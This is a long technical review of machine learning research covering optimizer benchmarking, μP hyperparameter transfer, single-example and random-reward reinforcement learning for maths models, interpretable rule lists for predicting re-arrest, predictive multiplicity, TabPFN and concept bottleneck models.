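Wen and colleagues instead tuned each optimizer separately. They varied one hyperparameter at a time, kept a change if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and cycled through the hyperparameters until no further change helped. They calculated each optimizer's speed-up by dividing the amount of data AdamW would need to reach a given loss by the amount that optimizer used.

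| Optimizer | Claimed speed-up | Re-measured, models up to 520 million parameters | Re-measured, 1.2 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | 2× | about 1.3× | about 1.1× |
| Soap | 1.4× | about 1.3× | about 1.1× |
| Sophia | 2× | no significant speed-up | – |

Soap's claim was the closest to the measured value, and its inventors were among the few who had tuned the baseline separately. Sophia's inventors had also tuned the learning rate for AdamW, but their code did not fully shuffle the training data, which made the best learning rate for AdamW much lower than it is with shuffled data. A well-tuned baseline can therefore be misleading if the training conditions are unusual.

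At 1.2 billion parameters, the remaining speed-up did not lead to better results on other tests. AdamW averaged 67.15% across ten benchmarks and Muon 66.98%. Extrapolating from smaller models, Wen and colleagues predict that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters with a standard amount of data. This prediction is much less certain than the measurements, because the largest model they extrapolated from has about a sixth as many parameters. At least one large model, Kimi K2, was trained with a variant of Muon.

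The ranking still depends on the setup. In a simultaneous study by Semenov and colleagues, two other optimizers beat Muon. Wen and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to that study's smaller batches (the number of tokens the model processes before each update). *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) disputes that the advantage of optimizers such as Muon and Soap shrinks as models grow. It attributes consistent gains to properly transferring hyperparameters between model sizes. If that is right, part of the decline could come from how researchers choose settings for the larger models.

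### Tuning a small model in place of a large one

Separate tuning is fairer but takes a lot of compute. A team can train a small model a hundred times with different settings but can rarely do so with a model of several billion parameters, and the best settings for a small model often fail on a large one. In one experiment on small image classifiers, the best learning rate changed by roughly a factor of ten as the hidden layers grew from 256 to 8,192 units.

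*Tensor Programs V* (Yang et al., 2022) addresses this with maximal update parametrization (μP). It scales the initial weights and learning rates according to the network's width, so that the best settings stay roughly the same as width changes. Developers can then tune a narrow model and copy its settings to a wide one.

For a hidden layer in which each unit has n inputs, the rule for Adam (AdamW without its form of weight decay) is

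initial variance of each weight = 1/n
learning rate = η · n₀/n

where n₀ is the number of inputs in the small model and η is the learning rate that worked there. The initial variance is the same as in common practice. The change is in the learning rate, which developers would otherwise keep constant across widths.

A unit whose inputs are all 1 or −1 shows why. At the start, its weighted sum has n random terms, each with variance 1/n, so the sum has a variance of 1 and a typical size of 1 at any width. Positive and negative terms largely cancel. The changes made by training do not cancel, because the gradient for each weight is proportional to its input. When a step raises the sum, weights with an input of 1 go up and weights with an input of −1 go down, so every change raises the sum. If each weight moves by the learning rate, the sum changes by n times the learning rate.

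Suppose a learning rate of 0.002 works well at a width of 256, and the large model has a width of 4,096.

| Width | Initial standard deviation of a weight | Learning rate | Change in the sum after one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.0625 | 0.002 | 0.512 |
| 4,096, learning rate copied | 0.0156 | 0.002 | 8.192 |
| 4,096, learning rate scaled | 0.0156 | 0.000125 | 0.512 |

With the copied rate, one step changes the sum by about eight times its original size, and training is likely to become unstable. Dividing the rate by 16 restores the behaviour of the small model.

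Lowering the whole network's learning rate enough to suit the hidden layers would leave the first layer almost untrained. In a language model, the first layer holds a list of numbers for each token, and its number of inputs doesn't grow with the model's width. μP therefore keeps the first layer's rate constant. It scales the output layer's rate like that of the hidden layers and makes the output layer's initial weights smaller, with a variance proportional to 1/n² instead of 1/n.

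The same arithmetic might explain part of PPO's failure with large networks, since more inputs mean a larger change per step at the same learning rate. But Yang and colleagues tested the rule on language, translation and image models, not on reinforcement learning.

In their largest experiment, the researchers tuned a model of about 40 million parameters with a width of 256 and copied the settings to a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters and a width of 4,096. The search used 7% as much computation as training the large model once. The large model had a validation loss of 1.98, compared with 2.03 for a model trained with the original settings. Some of this gain may have other causes. The comparison model mistakenly used a different form of attention (the part of a transformer that combines information from different tokens), and the tuned model used more precise arithmetic because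 its training had kept failing.

In a smaller translation experiment, which gives cleaner evidence, μP helped mainly by making a bad outcome less likely. With the same computing budget, the team could test either 5 settings on the full model or 64 on a model a quarter as wide, and they repeated each search 25 times. The typical translation score was only slightly better when they searched with the small model (35.33 against 35.00), but the score at the 25th percentile was 35.27 against 33.62. Copying settings from the small model without μP made training fail altogether.

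The method has limits, several of which Yang and colleagues report. Settings that control overfitting, such as weight decay, do not carry over reliably, because their best values depend on the amount of data as well as the size of the model. The team suggests that the small model have a width of at least 256 and train for at least 5,000 steps. Copying settings to a deeper network has less theoretical support than copying them to a wider one, and it failed for one common transformer design.

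Later work has also had to derive new rules for new optimizers. For Muon, *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains* gives a learning rate proportional to the square root of the ratio of a layer's outputs to its inputs. When a layer has as many outputs as inputs, this rate does not change with width, so applying Adam's rule would make it 16 times too small in the example above. *Towards a Principled Muon under μP* (2026) is another attempt to give hyperparameter transfer for Muon a sound basis.

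Wen and colleagues took a more empirical approach. They tuned hyperparameters for 12 combinations of model size and amount of data, fitted a curve to the best values of each sensitive hyperparameter, and used the curves to predict values for larger models. For AdamW at 1.2 billion parameters, the predicted settings gave a loss within 0.003 of the best they could find. This method can handle weight decay and batch size as well as the learning rate, but it requires running the 12 searches first.

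### One mathematics problem

Since about 2024, developers have used reinforcement learning to improve language models' reasoning. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes several answers to a problem, and a program gives each answer a reward of 1 if its final result matches the label and 0 otherwise. The label is only the final result, so nobody has to write out a solution.

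A popular algorithm for this, GRPO, takes each answer's reward, subtracts the average reward of its group, and divides by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight answers are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct answer gets a value of about 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes the tokens in the correct answers more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely. If all eight answers are correct or all are wrong, every value is zero and the group has no effect.

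In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) reduced the training set to a single problem. Their main model was Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which Alibaba had already trained on mathematical text. Its score on MATH500, a benchmark of 500 problems, rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, and its average across six mathematics benchmarks from 17.6% to 35.7%. Training on 1,209 problems gave almost the same results, 73.6% and 35.9%.

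These figures come from a geometry problem. The team looked more closely at another problem, about wind on a sail. Training on it worked about as well (74.0% on MATH500, against 74.4% for the geometry problem, with each model at its best point in training). The pressure P is proportional to the sail's area A and the cube of the wind speed V, so P = kAV³, and the given values lead to V = ∛2048. The label was 12.8, but the cube root is about 12.7. Before training, the model could already reach the last step, and 57.8% of its answers were 12.7.

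Training on a single problem required few labels but a great deal of computation. The model wrote 1,024 answers to the problem at each step, or about 1.4 million over 1,400 steps. It reached almost 100% accuracy on that problem within 100 steps, yet its benchmark scores kept rising. Much later, its answers to the training problem became a mix of correct working and multilingual gibberish, while its answers to the benchmark problems stayed readable.

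Wang and colleagues also used more than one label. To choose the two problems, they first trained a model on all 1,209 labelled problems and looked for those on which its accuracy varied most. This matters less because most of the other problems they tried also raised the MATH500 score by about 30 points. They also used benchmark scores to choose which saved version of each model to report, and this makes all the trained models look somewhat better than they are.

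The team changed the label to find out what it contributed. The next table gives the best MATH500 score in each case for the sail problem, so its figures differ slightly from the headline result.

| Training on the sail problem | MATH500 |
|---|---|
| No training | 36.0% |
| Label 12.8, as in the dataset | 74.8% |
| Label 12.7, the correct value | 73.4% |
| Label 4, which the model sometimes guesses | 57.0% |
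| A large wrong number that the model never guesses | 64.4% |
| No reward, only a term that encourages varied answers | 63.4% |

The most surprising result is in the last row, where training used only the extra term, an entropy loss. This term raises the score when the model spreads its probability over more tokens, and it uses no label. Twenty steps of this training produced 27 of the roughly 38 points gained on MATH500. The average over the six benchmarks rose by only about 7 points, compared with 18 for full training on the geometry problem, so the reward did contribute there.

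Much of the gain probably came from better formatting. In one example, the untrained model repeated the problem, wrote "Highlight" several times and gave no final answer. A marking program counts this as wrong whether or not the model could have solved the problem. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that fixing such habits may explain most of the improvement for some training problems and much of it for the full dataset. They report, however, that the sail problem produced gains beyond this.

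Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a model from Meta, improved much less. Training on one problem raised its MATH500 score from 40.8% to 45.8%, while training with the entropy term and no reward raised it to 47.8%. The two-point difference could easily be chance on a 500-question test, but there is no sign that the single label helped this model more than training without labels did.

### Random rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, went further and rewarded answers at random. This raised the larger Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on the same benchmark, MATH-500, by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points when they rewarded correct answers.

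| Reward | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| Answer matches the correct label | 29.1 points |
| Answer matches the model's own most common answer | 27.1 points |
| Correct label, but only one training problem | 26.0 points |
| Answer matches a wrong label | 24.1 points |
| Random | 21.4 points |
| Answer has the right format | 13.8 points |

The single-problem result therefore exceeds the random one by less than five points. The same random and wrong rewards often produced no gain on Llama 3 or OLMo 2, an open model family. Someone who tested only Qwen could have concluded that almost any reward improves a model's mathematics.

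Shao and colleagues trace the consistent effect of random rewards to clipping, a safety limit in GRPO. Without clipping, the updates should cancel out on average, because a coin toss favours right and wrong answers equally. For each token, GRPO calculates the ratio of its new probability to its old one, and stops encouraging a change once the ratio leaves a range such as 0.8 to 1.2. A token with a probability of 2% reaches the upper limit at 2.4%, but a token with a probability of 90% would have to reach 108%, so the upper limit never applies to it. Random updates can therefore make already common behaviour more common.

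One such behaviour in Qwen2.5-Math was reasoning by writing computer code without running it. Its frequency rose from 65% to over 90% under the spurious rewards. If answers written this way are more often correct, accuracy rises even though the reward contains no information about the answers. A model without a similarly useful behaviour would gain nothing.

Other researchers suspect that the gains from random rewards come from memorisation. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of work on faulty rewards, reports a test in which models were given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and had to complete the rest. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed 54.6% of the problems and Llama3.1-8B only 3.8%, so Qwen had very probably seen many of them before. The gains from random rewards also largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer mathematics contest, and on an uncontaminated benchmark only correct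 rewards gave stable gains. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues from such evidence that contaminated benchmarks make these results unreliable. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) identifies network layers that, it argues, switch the model from reasoning to recalling memorised answers.

Memorisation does not seem to explain everything, since Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, find that spurious rewards can help even without contamination. They confirm that clipping makes a model's outputs less varied under random rewards, but report that reducing variety is not enough to improve performance. *Checking the Checkers* describes a related explanation, that the strength of the starting model matters most. The reasons given are that clipping is too weak to carry a useful signal and that some models outside the Qwen family also improve. The studies used different prompts,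 models and clipping settings, and the review leaves the question open.

The contamination evidence seems the most important for anyone reading the scores, because a high score on problems the model has seen is weak evidence of reasoning under any of the three explanations. Wang's own results on AIME 2025 also give no support to the idea that one label is as good as a thousand. Training on one problem raised the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 4.1 points, and training on the 1,209 problems raised it by 7.9. The contest has only 30 questions, so the gap is about one question.

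### What a claim about few labels has to rule out

The problem of the untuned baseline recurs in these experiments, where the baseline is a starting model instead of an old optimizer. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in several reinforcement learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official or standardised results for the same models, and found discrepancies. They argue that training should at least beat a better prompt, which can be hard. In *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up by Shao's team, an irrelevant prompt improved the MATH-500 score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 19.4% over the default prompt, without any training. If that figure is in percentage points, it is almost as large as the gain from random rewards.

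The results also do not show that wrong labels are harmless. In Wang's experiment, the score was about 16 points lower with a wrong label that the model could guess than with the correct one. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) disputes the more optimistic claims. Two techniques meant to stabilise training did no better than plain GRPO on what the paper calls a truly noisy dataset.

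The evidence supports a more limited conclusion, that a model which has already learned a skill from other data may need few labels, or none, to start using it reliably. This is useful to developers, but most of the learning took place in pretraining, so the amount of data used in the last stage is a poor estimate of how much the skill required. For the same reason, the method may fail on a model, or in a subject, where pretraining taught less.

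A team that wants to attribute a gain to one label can repeat the training with a random reward and with no reward, start from a well-chosen prompt, and include a second model family and problems written after both models were trained. Only the new problems need new labels. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that training on a single well-designed problem improves reasoning in physics, chemistry and biology as well as mathematics, and does so more than training on larger datasets. These controls would be valuable there, because a model could gain 27 points on MATH500 from a problem whose answer it never received, so beating a larger dataset does not by itself show that the model learned from the problem.

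## Predicting re-arrest with a short list of rules

Another response to opacity is to replace the network with a model that a person can read. This is easiest when the data form a table whose columns already mean something, such as age or number of previous offences. American courts use such data when deciding on bail and parole, often with the help of COMPAS, a score that estimates how likely a defendant is to be arrested again. Its maker, Northpointe (now Equivant), keeps the formula secret. Calculating the score requires answers to more than 130 questions, including whether the defendant's parents separated or went to prison.

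In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published COMPAS scores and later criminal records for people in Broward County, Florida, and argued that the score was biased against black defendants. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, used these data to test whether a fully readable model could do as well as COMPAS. They had complete records for 6,907 people, of whom 46% faced a new charge within two years. Their algorithm, CORELS, produced this model:

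1. If the person is male and aged 18–20, predict re-arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21–23 and has two or three prior offences, predict re-arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict re-arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no re-arrest.

Suppose a 22-year-old man has two prior offences. Rule 1 does not apply because he is over 20. Rule 2 does, so the model predicts re-arrest without using the remaining rules. He can see that the model would predict no re-arrest if he were 24 or had only one prior offence, and he can check whether the court has his age and record right.

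Angelino and colleagues divided the data into ten parts. For each part, they trained a list on the other nine and tested it on that part. The lists were right for 66.5% of people on average. COMPAS was right for 66.0%, when a medium or high score was counted as a prediction of re-arrest. A list that used only age and prior offences had similar accuracy. Eight other algorithms, including random forests (which combine many decision trees), did not differ significantly from CORELS in accuracy.

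The comparison has two weaknesses. The researchers ran most of the other algorithms at their default settings, so tuning might have improved them. CORELS also learned from Broward County's own records, whereas experts designed COMPAS without machine learning. A test in another county would be fairer to COMPAS.

### How CORELS proves that a list is the best

CORELS looks for the list d that minimises

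R(d) = share of training examples misclassified + λK

where K is the number of rules, not counting the final "otherwise", and λ is a penalty per rule. With λ = 0.005, an extra rule must reduce the error by at least half a percentage point, or about 31 of the 6,217 people in a training set.

The Florida data gave about 122 possible conditions, such as "male and aged 18–20", which can form about 25 billion ordered lists of five. Most programs that build decision trees choose the best-looking condition at each step and never go back, so they give no measure of how far the resulting tree is from the best possible one. CORELS instead builds lists one rule at a time and uses a method called branch and bound to discard large groups of lists without checking each one.

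This works because a later rule cannot change the prediction for anyone to whom an earlier rule already applies. The mistakes in the first part of a list are therefore permanent, and for every list that begins with a partial list p,

R(d) ≥ share misclassified by the rules in p + λ × number of rules in p

Suppose the best list so far has three rules and misclassifies 33.5% of people, so its score is 0.335 + 0.015 = 0.350. If a partial list of two rules already misclassifies 34.2%, no list that begins with it can score below 0.342 + 0.010 = 0.352, so CORELS can discard all such lists.

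Other bounds narrow the search further. Each rule must classify at least a share λ of people correctly, since otherwise removing it would improve the score. If two partial lists contain the same conditions in a different order, they apply to the same people, so CORELS keeps only the more accurate one. With 100 conditions and up to five rules, this alone reduces the number of partial lists from about 9.1 billion to 390 million. If people with identical recorded features had different outcomes, every list must be wrong about some of them, which raises the lower bound.

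CORELS has proved a list optimal once no remaining partial list could lead to a better one. Angelino and colleagues report that this generally takes up to about ten minutes. The proof covers only the training data, the available conditions and the chosen λ, so another kind of model might still do better, and another list might do better on new people. But if the optimal list performs badly, the researchers know that a faulty search was not the cause.

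### Explaining a model or replacing it

Cynthia Rudin, who helped develop CORELS, used it in a broader argument in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018; journal version 2019). Suppose a court uses a black box together with a separate, readable model that explains it. If the two always agree, the court can use the readable model and discard the black box. If they agree, say, 90% of the time, the readable model is wrong about what the black box predicts for about one defendant in ten, and Rudin concludes that the court then cannot trust either model.

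An explanation can give the right output for the wrong reason, so a court would not catch every faulty explanation by comparing the two outputs for each defendant and ignoring the explanation when they differ. Rudin's example is ProPublica's analysis, which fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores and found that race mattered even after accounting for age and criminal history. She argues that COMPAS is probably not linear and may not use race at all. Age and criminal history are correlated with race in these data, so race could help a linear model approximate a curved relationship that it cannot represent directly.

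The last step in the argument is the empirical claim that a readable model can be equally accurate, which would leave no reason to accept these risks. Rudin reports that she has never come across a high-stakes problem that needed a complete black box. She suggests banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker proposal would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task.

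I find the argument convincing for a court that has to justify a decision to a defendant. It is less convincing for developers looking for faults, because an imperfect explanation can still suggest a useful experiment, as the saliency maps did for the COVID-19 classifiers. COMPAS is also an unusual black box because, as Rudin notes, its documentation suggests that people could interpret it if the company published it. The comparison with CORELS therefore suggests that the courts gained no accuracy by using a secret model, but we can learn little from it about deep networks.

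A short rule list also makes omissions easier to see and leaves fewer opportunities for clerical mistakes. COMPAS does not take the seriousness of the current charge into account, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. They could see such an omission at once in a short rule list. If each entry on a form has a 1% chance of being wrong, about 73% of forms with 130 entries contain at least one error, compared with 3% of forms with three entries.

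### The asthma rule

The best-known example of a readable model exposing a fault comes from medicine. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. A neural network was the most accurate, but a rule-based model trained on the same data had learned that asthma lowers the risk of death.

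The pattern was real because hospitals often sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment improved their chances of survival. A hospital that followed the rule could have sent home the patients who most needed that treatment. The researchers chose not to use the network because it had probably learned the same pattern and perhaps others that nobody could see.

Rich Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem in 2015 with an additive model, which has roughly the form

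risk score = c + f1(age) + f2(asthma) + f3(blood pressure) + …

Each function depends on one column, or sometimes two, so a doctor can look at its graph. The asthma term again lowered the predicted risk, but a doctor could see and correct it. An ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the problem, because asthma patients in the test data had received the same extra care. Reading the model helps only if the reader knows enough medicine to recognise that a term is dangerous. Deleting the term may not be enough if other columns reveal who has asthma.

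### Why a simple model can be accurate

It may seem surprising that three rules can match much more complex models. Rudin's explanation involves the Rashomon set, named after a film in which four characters describe the same crimes differently. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define it for a class of models F as

Rashomon set = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f̂) + θ }

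where L is the loss on the training data, f̂ is the model in F with the lowest loss, and θ is the extra loss we are willing to accept. The Rashomon ratio is the share of F that belongs to this set.

Suppose that F contains 100,000 models, and that a small number, m, are simple and scattered at random among the others. If the Rashomon ratio is r, the probability that the Rashomon set contains at least one simple model is about 1 − (1 − r)^m. With 526 simple models, this is about 99.5% if the ratio is 1%, but only 41% if it is 0.1%. A larger Rashomon set therefore makes it more likely that some simple model is nearly as accurate as the best one.

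Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that simple models are not a random sample, but they also show that a large set is enough under the more realistic conditions that similar models have similar losses and every complex model has a simple one close to it. Measuring the set directly can be hard, but developers can run several standard algorithms first. If these all score about the same, as they did on the Florida data, the set may well be large, and a search for an interpretable model is more likely to succeed.

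Noise in the data may partly explain why the three rules succeed. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) show in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* that noisier datasets lead to larger Rashomon ratios because of the way analysts train models on them. If re-arrest depends largely on events the data doesn't record, complex models have little advantage over simple ones. Much of the three rules' success may therefore be due to the difficulty of predicting re-arrest with any model.

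### Equally accurate models that disagree about people

A disadvantage of a large Rashomon set is that equally accurate models can make different predictions about the same person. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun, 2019) illustrates this with the task from the first section, in which the right answer is "yes" when exactly one of two inputs is on. The paper places 25 people at each of the four combinations of inputs and allows only linear classifiers. Four classifiers tie for the best result, each getting 75 people right and a different group of 25 wrong. Any two of them disagree about 50 people, and everybody's prediction depends on which classifier the developer picks.

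Marx and colleagues measure the problem in two ways. Ambiguity is the share of people whose prediction would change under at least one competing model. Discrepancy is the largest share whose predictions would change if the developer switched to a single competing model. In the example, ambiguity is 100% and discrepancy is 50%.

When two models give different yes-or-no answers about a person, exactly one of them is wrong. They therefore cannot disagree about more people than the total number of mistakes they make. If the original model has an error rate of e and the competing model's is at most ε higher, then

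discrepancy ≤ 2e + ε

For a model that is wrong about a third of people, this allows disagreement about roughly two thirds of all people. The actual figures for the ProPublica data were lower. A linear model only 1% less accurate than the best one gave over 17% of people a different prediction, and 44% of people would have received a different prediction from at least one such model.

Changing some of the training data can also change CORELS's predictions. Any two of its ten training sets from the Florida data had eight ninths of their people in common. In seven of the ten runs, the best rule list predicted no re-arrest for a 24-year-old with two prior offences. In the other three, an additional rule for people aged 23–25 reversed this prediction.

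Models can even agree on every yes-or-no answer and still give very different risks. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) gives an example in which a person's estimated risk is 9.3% under one model and 40.0% under another. A judge who sees the percentage could easily treat that person differently depending on which model was used.

Rudin sees this freedom as an advantage, because an expert can choose the most readable or sensible model without losing accuracy. That is true for the expert, but the 24-year-old could reasonably ask why the court chose a list that counts against him. The list shows exactly how it produced the prediction, but not why the court should prefer it to an equally accurate list. Marx and colleagues suggest that people whose predictions depend on the choice of model should have a say in that choice and be able to contest the result. A court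 could also ignore the prediction in such cases.

### What readable rules leave unsolved

Simple rules can also be unfair. Angelino and colleagues found that CORELS, like COMPAS, wrongly predicted re-arrest more often for black defendants than for white ones. The best rule lists did not use race, even when the researchers made it available. But they did use age and prior offences, and black defendants in the data tended to be younger and had more recorded crimes, 4.4 on average compared with 2.6.

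The model also predicts new charges rather than new crimes. If police charge one group more readily for the same behaviour, this affects both the record of prior offences and the label. The printed list also treats men and women differently, predicting re-arrest for a 19-year-old man with no record but not for a woman of the same age with no record. Anyone can see this difference and object to it, which is harder with COMPAS, but people still have to decide whether it is acceptable.

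Low accuracy may be the more serious problem. Predicting "no re-arrest" for everyone would be right 54% of the time. CORELS and COMPAS are only about 12 percentage points better, and are still wrong for about one person in three. Angelino and colleagues accept that current justice data do not support highly accurate predictions, but consider the models useful because judges cannot memorize whole databases. The rules' similar accuracy to COMPAS is a good reason not to pay for COMPAS, but a much weaker reason to detain somebody based on the rules.

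The method also depends on columns with meaningful names. A rule such as "if pixel 4,017 is brighter than 0.6" is readable but meaningless to a radiologist, because a pixel's meaning depends on the pixels around it. Rudin agrees that using only a few pixels would make no sense, and for images she instead favors networks designed to be interpretable.

### A rival that needs few labels

Even on tables, interpretable models now face stronger competition. In 2025 Hollmann and colleagues published a version of TabPFN, a network for small tables, in *Nature*. According to *Accurate predictions of properties of energetic materials with tabular foundation models* (2026), TabPFN is a transformer that its developers trained to predict missing answers using only artificial tables, which they generated from random systems of causes and effects. A user gives it a new table of labelled examples along with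 the cases to predict, and it returns the predictions without changing its weights.

This saves labels because the artificial tables come with their answers, and the network can apply what it learned from them to a real table with few labelled rows. Later versions accept much larger tables. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) lists these approximate limits:

| Version | Rows | Columns |
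|---|---|---|
| TabPFN (2023) | 1,000 | 100 |
| TabPFNv2 (2025) | 10,000 | 500 |
| TabPFN-2.5 (2025) | 50,000 | 2,000 |
| TabPFN-3 (2026) | 1,000,000 | 200 |

Version 3.5 of TabPFN has since followed. *TabPFN-3* (2026) reports that version 2 was the first model of its kind to beat carefully tuned gradient-boosted trees on standard benchmarks. Boosted trees, which add many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting earlier errors, had been the usual choice for data in tables for decades.

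The advantage does not hold on every dataset. *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) compares TabPFN-3 with XGBoost, a popular program for boosted trees, on clinical data. TabPFN-3 scored higher on a diabetes dataset (0.842 against 0.828) but lower on two collections of hospital data, MIMIC (0.792 against 0.819) and eICU (0.759 against 0.792). The study also found that half of TabPFN-3's 24 layers add little, since it still scored 0.841 on the diabetes dataset without them.

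A shallower TabPFN would still be opaque. Its prediction for a defendant depends on the network's weights and on all the labelled people in the table, so the defendant has no rule to check. The developers can convert *TabPFN-2.5* (2025) into a small network or a collection of trees that keeps most of its accuracy. The converted model predicts much faster, but a person can't easily follow a large collection of trees either.

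### How much accuracy readability costs

Researchers still dispute whether interpretable models are generally less accurate, and *Improving Explanations* (2026) reviews both positions. Rudin calls the trade-off between interpretability and accuracy a myth for data with meaningful columns. She also argues that reading a model can improve accuracy. When her team predicted failures in New York's electrical grid, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, but interpreting the results helped the team correct the data, which significantly improved performance.

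Some recent work supports her. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) compared an explainable boosting machine, a modern additive model, with nine alternatives. In one set of tests, the additive model scored 0.8430, the same as XGBoost and 0.001 below the best alternative, a tabular foundation model called TabICL. Making predictions for 88,413 people took the additive model 0.1 seconds and TabICL over 19 minutes.

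Other results depend heavily on the dataset. *XNNTab* (2025) compares models on seven datasets by macro F1, a score from 0 to 1 that gives each class equal weight. The best interpretable model was 0.002 ahead of XGBoost on one dataset and 0.064 behind on another. The choice of interpretable model mattered even more. On one dataset, logistic regression scored 0.358, a decision tree 0.932 and XGBoost 0.974. *XNNTab* also counts its own neural network as interpretable because it uses features from a sparse autoencoder. People still have to work out what those features mean, so this standard is looser than the one a list of three rules meets.

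Interpretable models can also take longer to build. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* tested sixteen interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found that those designed to produce very compact models needed significantly more training time, which it calls an "interpretability tax". A few more hours of computing hardly matter for a model that a court will use for years.

*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) provides evidence against Rudin's view. Its black box had an AUC of 0.917, compared with 0.900 for an additive model, and predictions reconstructed from explanations of the black box were almost as accurate as the black box's own. The study concludes that a black box with explanations can work well.

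These results show that making a model interpretable sometimes reduces its accuracy on tabular data, but not always. Rudin's weaker proposal, to report how well an interpretable model performs on the same task, therefore seems sensible, because a court or hospital could then see how much accuracy it would lose by using that model.

The last study also illustrates another of her concerns, that explaining a black box leaves two models to check. It used LIME, which explains a prediction by fitting a simple model to the black box's behaviour near one input. During development, the researchers found that reading the most obvious entry in LIME's output reversed every explanation, making factors that raised the prediction appear to lower it. They now check for this error by running LIME on a model whose behaviour they already know, but a defendant who receives only the explanation cannot do the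 same.

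## Networks built to be readable, through named concepts or sparse connections

A short rule list can work for defendants because the columns of the table already mean something. Pixels don't, but a network can turn them into columns that do. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained a network to estimate ten findings from a knee X-ray, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, and then to calculate the severity of arthritis from those ten numbers alone. If x is the image, the model is

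ĉ = g(x)
ŷ = f(ĉ)

where g is a convolutional network, ĉ is the list of estimated findings (the concepts), f is a much smaller network and ŷ is the predicted grade. The list ĉ is the bottleneck, because f receives nothing else about the image.

Koh and colleagues trained the two parts in three ways. In independent training, g learns to predict the concepts from images, while f learns to predict the grade from the concept values that radiologists recorded. In sequential training, g learns first and f then learns from g's estimates, including their mistakes. In joint training, both learn at once by minimising

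loss = error in the grade + λ · (sum of the errors in the concepts)

With λ = 0, joint training produces an ordinary network, whose middle layer need not match the concepts at all.

The researchers used 36,369 knee X-rays, graded from 0 to 3. They also trained models to identify 200 species of bird from 112 attributes, such as wing colour.

| Model | Knee X-rays, typical error in the grade | Birds, share misclassified |
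|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on the knee task. This is a favourable case, because radiologists use the same findings to assign the grade, so the ten numbers contain most of the information f needs. The bird attributes are less complete, and every bottleneck model made more mistakes on the bird task than the ordinary network did.

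One could instead train an ordinary network and look for the concepts in it afterwards. Koh and colleagues tried this with linear probes, which predicted the findings with a typical error of 0.68, compared with 0.53 for the bottleneck models. With a probe, a doctor also has no clear way to change one finding and see how the grade changes.

### Correcting a finding

Suppose the second stage is linear and, with invented weights,

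grade = 0.1 + 0.6 · narrowing + 0.4 · spurs + 0.1 · calcification

For one patient, the network estimates narrowing at 1, spurs at 2 and calcification at 1, so the grade is 1.6. The doctor sees that the supposed spur is a flaw in the image and changes the spur score from 2 to 0. This lowers the grade by 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, from 1.6 to 0.8. If the true grade is 1, the error drops from 0.6 to 0.2.

A correction can also make the prediction less accurate. If the network had underestimated the narrowing, and the right value was 2, correcting both findings would give 1.4. The original 1.6 was closer to this than the 0.8 from correcting only the spurs, because the two mistakes had partly cancelled out.

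When Koh and colleagues corrected two of the ten estimates by replacing them with the recorded values, the typical error in the grade fell from over 0.4 to about 0.3. But the researchers looked up those values rather than asking a doctor to make the corrections, and most of the values came from a single radiologist. According to *ClinNet* (2026), the same knee X-ray often gets different grades from different radiologists, and even from the same radiologist on different occasions, particularly in early disease.

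The benefit also depended on how the researchers had built the model. Independent training gave the best results when they corrected all ten findings, as expected, because the second stage, f, had learned from recorded values. Corrections helped less when the second stage was linear than when it was the small network they normally used, although the two were about equally accurate before correction. Koh and colleagues could not explain this difference. It is awkward because the linear version would be the easiest for a doctor to follow.

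### The price in labels

Each training image needs ten concept labels as well as a grade. A sequential model trained on about a quarter of the knee data matched an ordinary network trained on all of it, so the concepts did reduce the number of images required. But with eleven labels per image, that quarter needs about 2.75 times as many labels as the full dataset with grades alone. This could still be cheaper if X-rays are hard to obtain, or if, as Koh and colleagues suggest, a doctor already looking at an image can add the findings quickly.

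They also analysed a simplified case in which every relationship is linear. With d inputs, k concepts and a very large training set, the avoidable error of an independent bottleneck, divided by that of an ordinary model, is at most

((k/d) · σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²)

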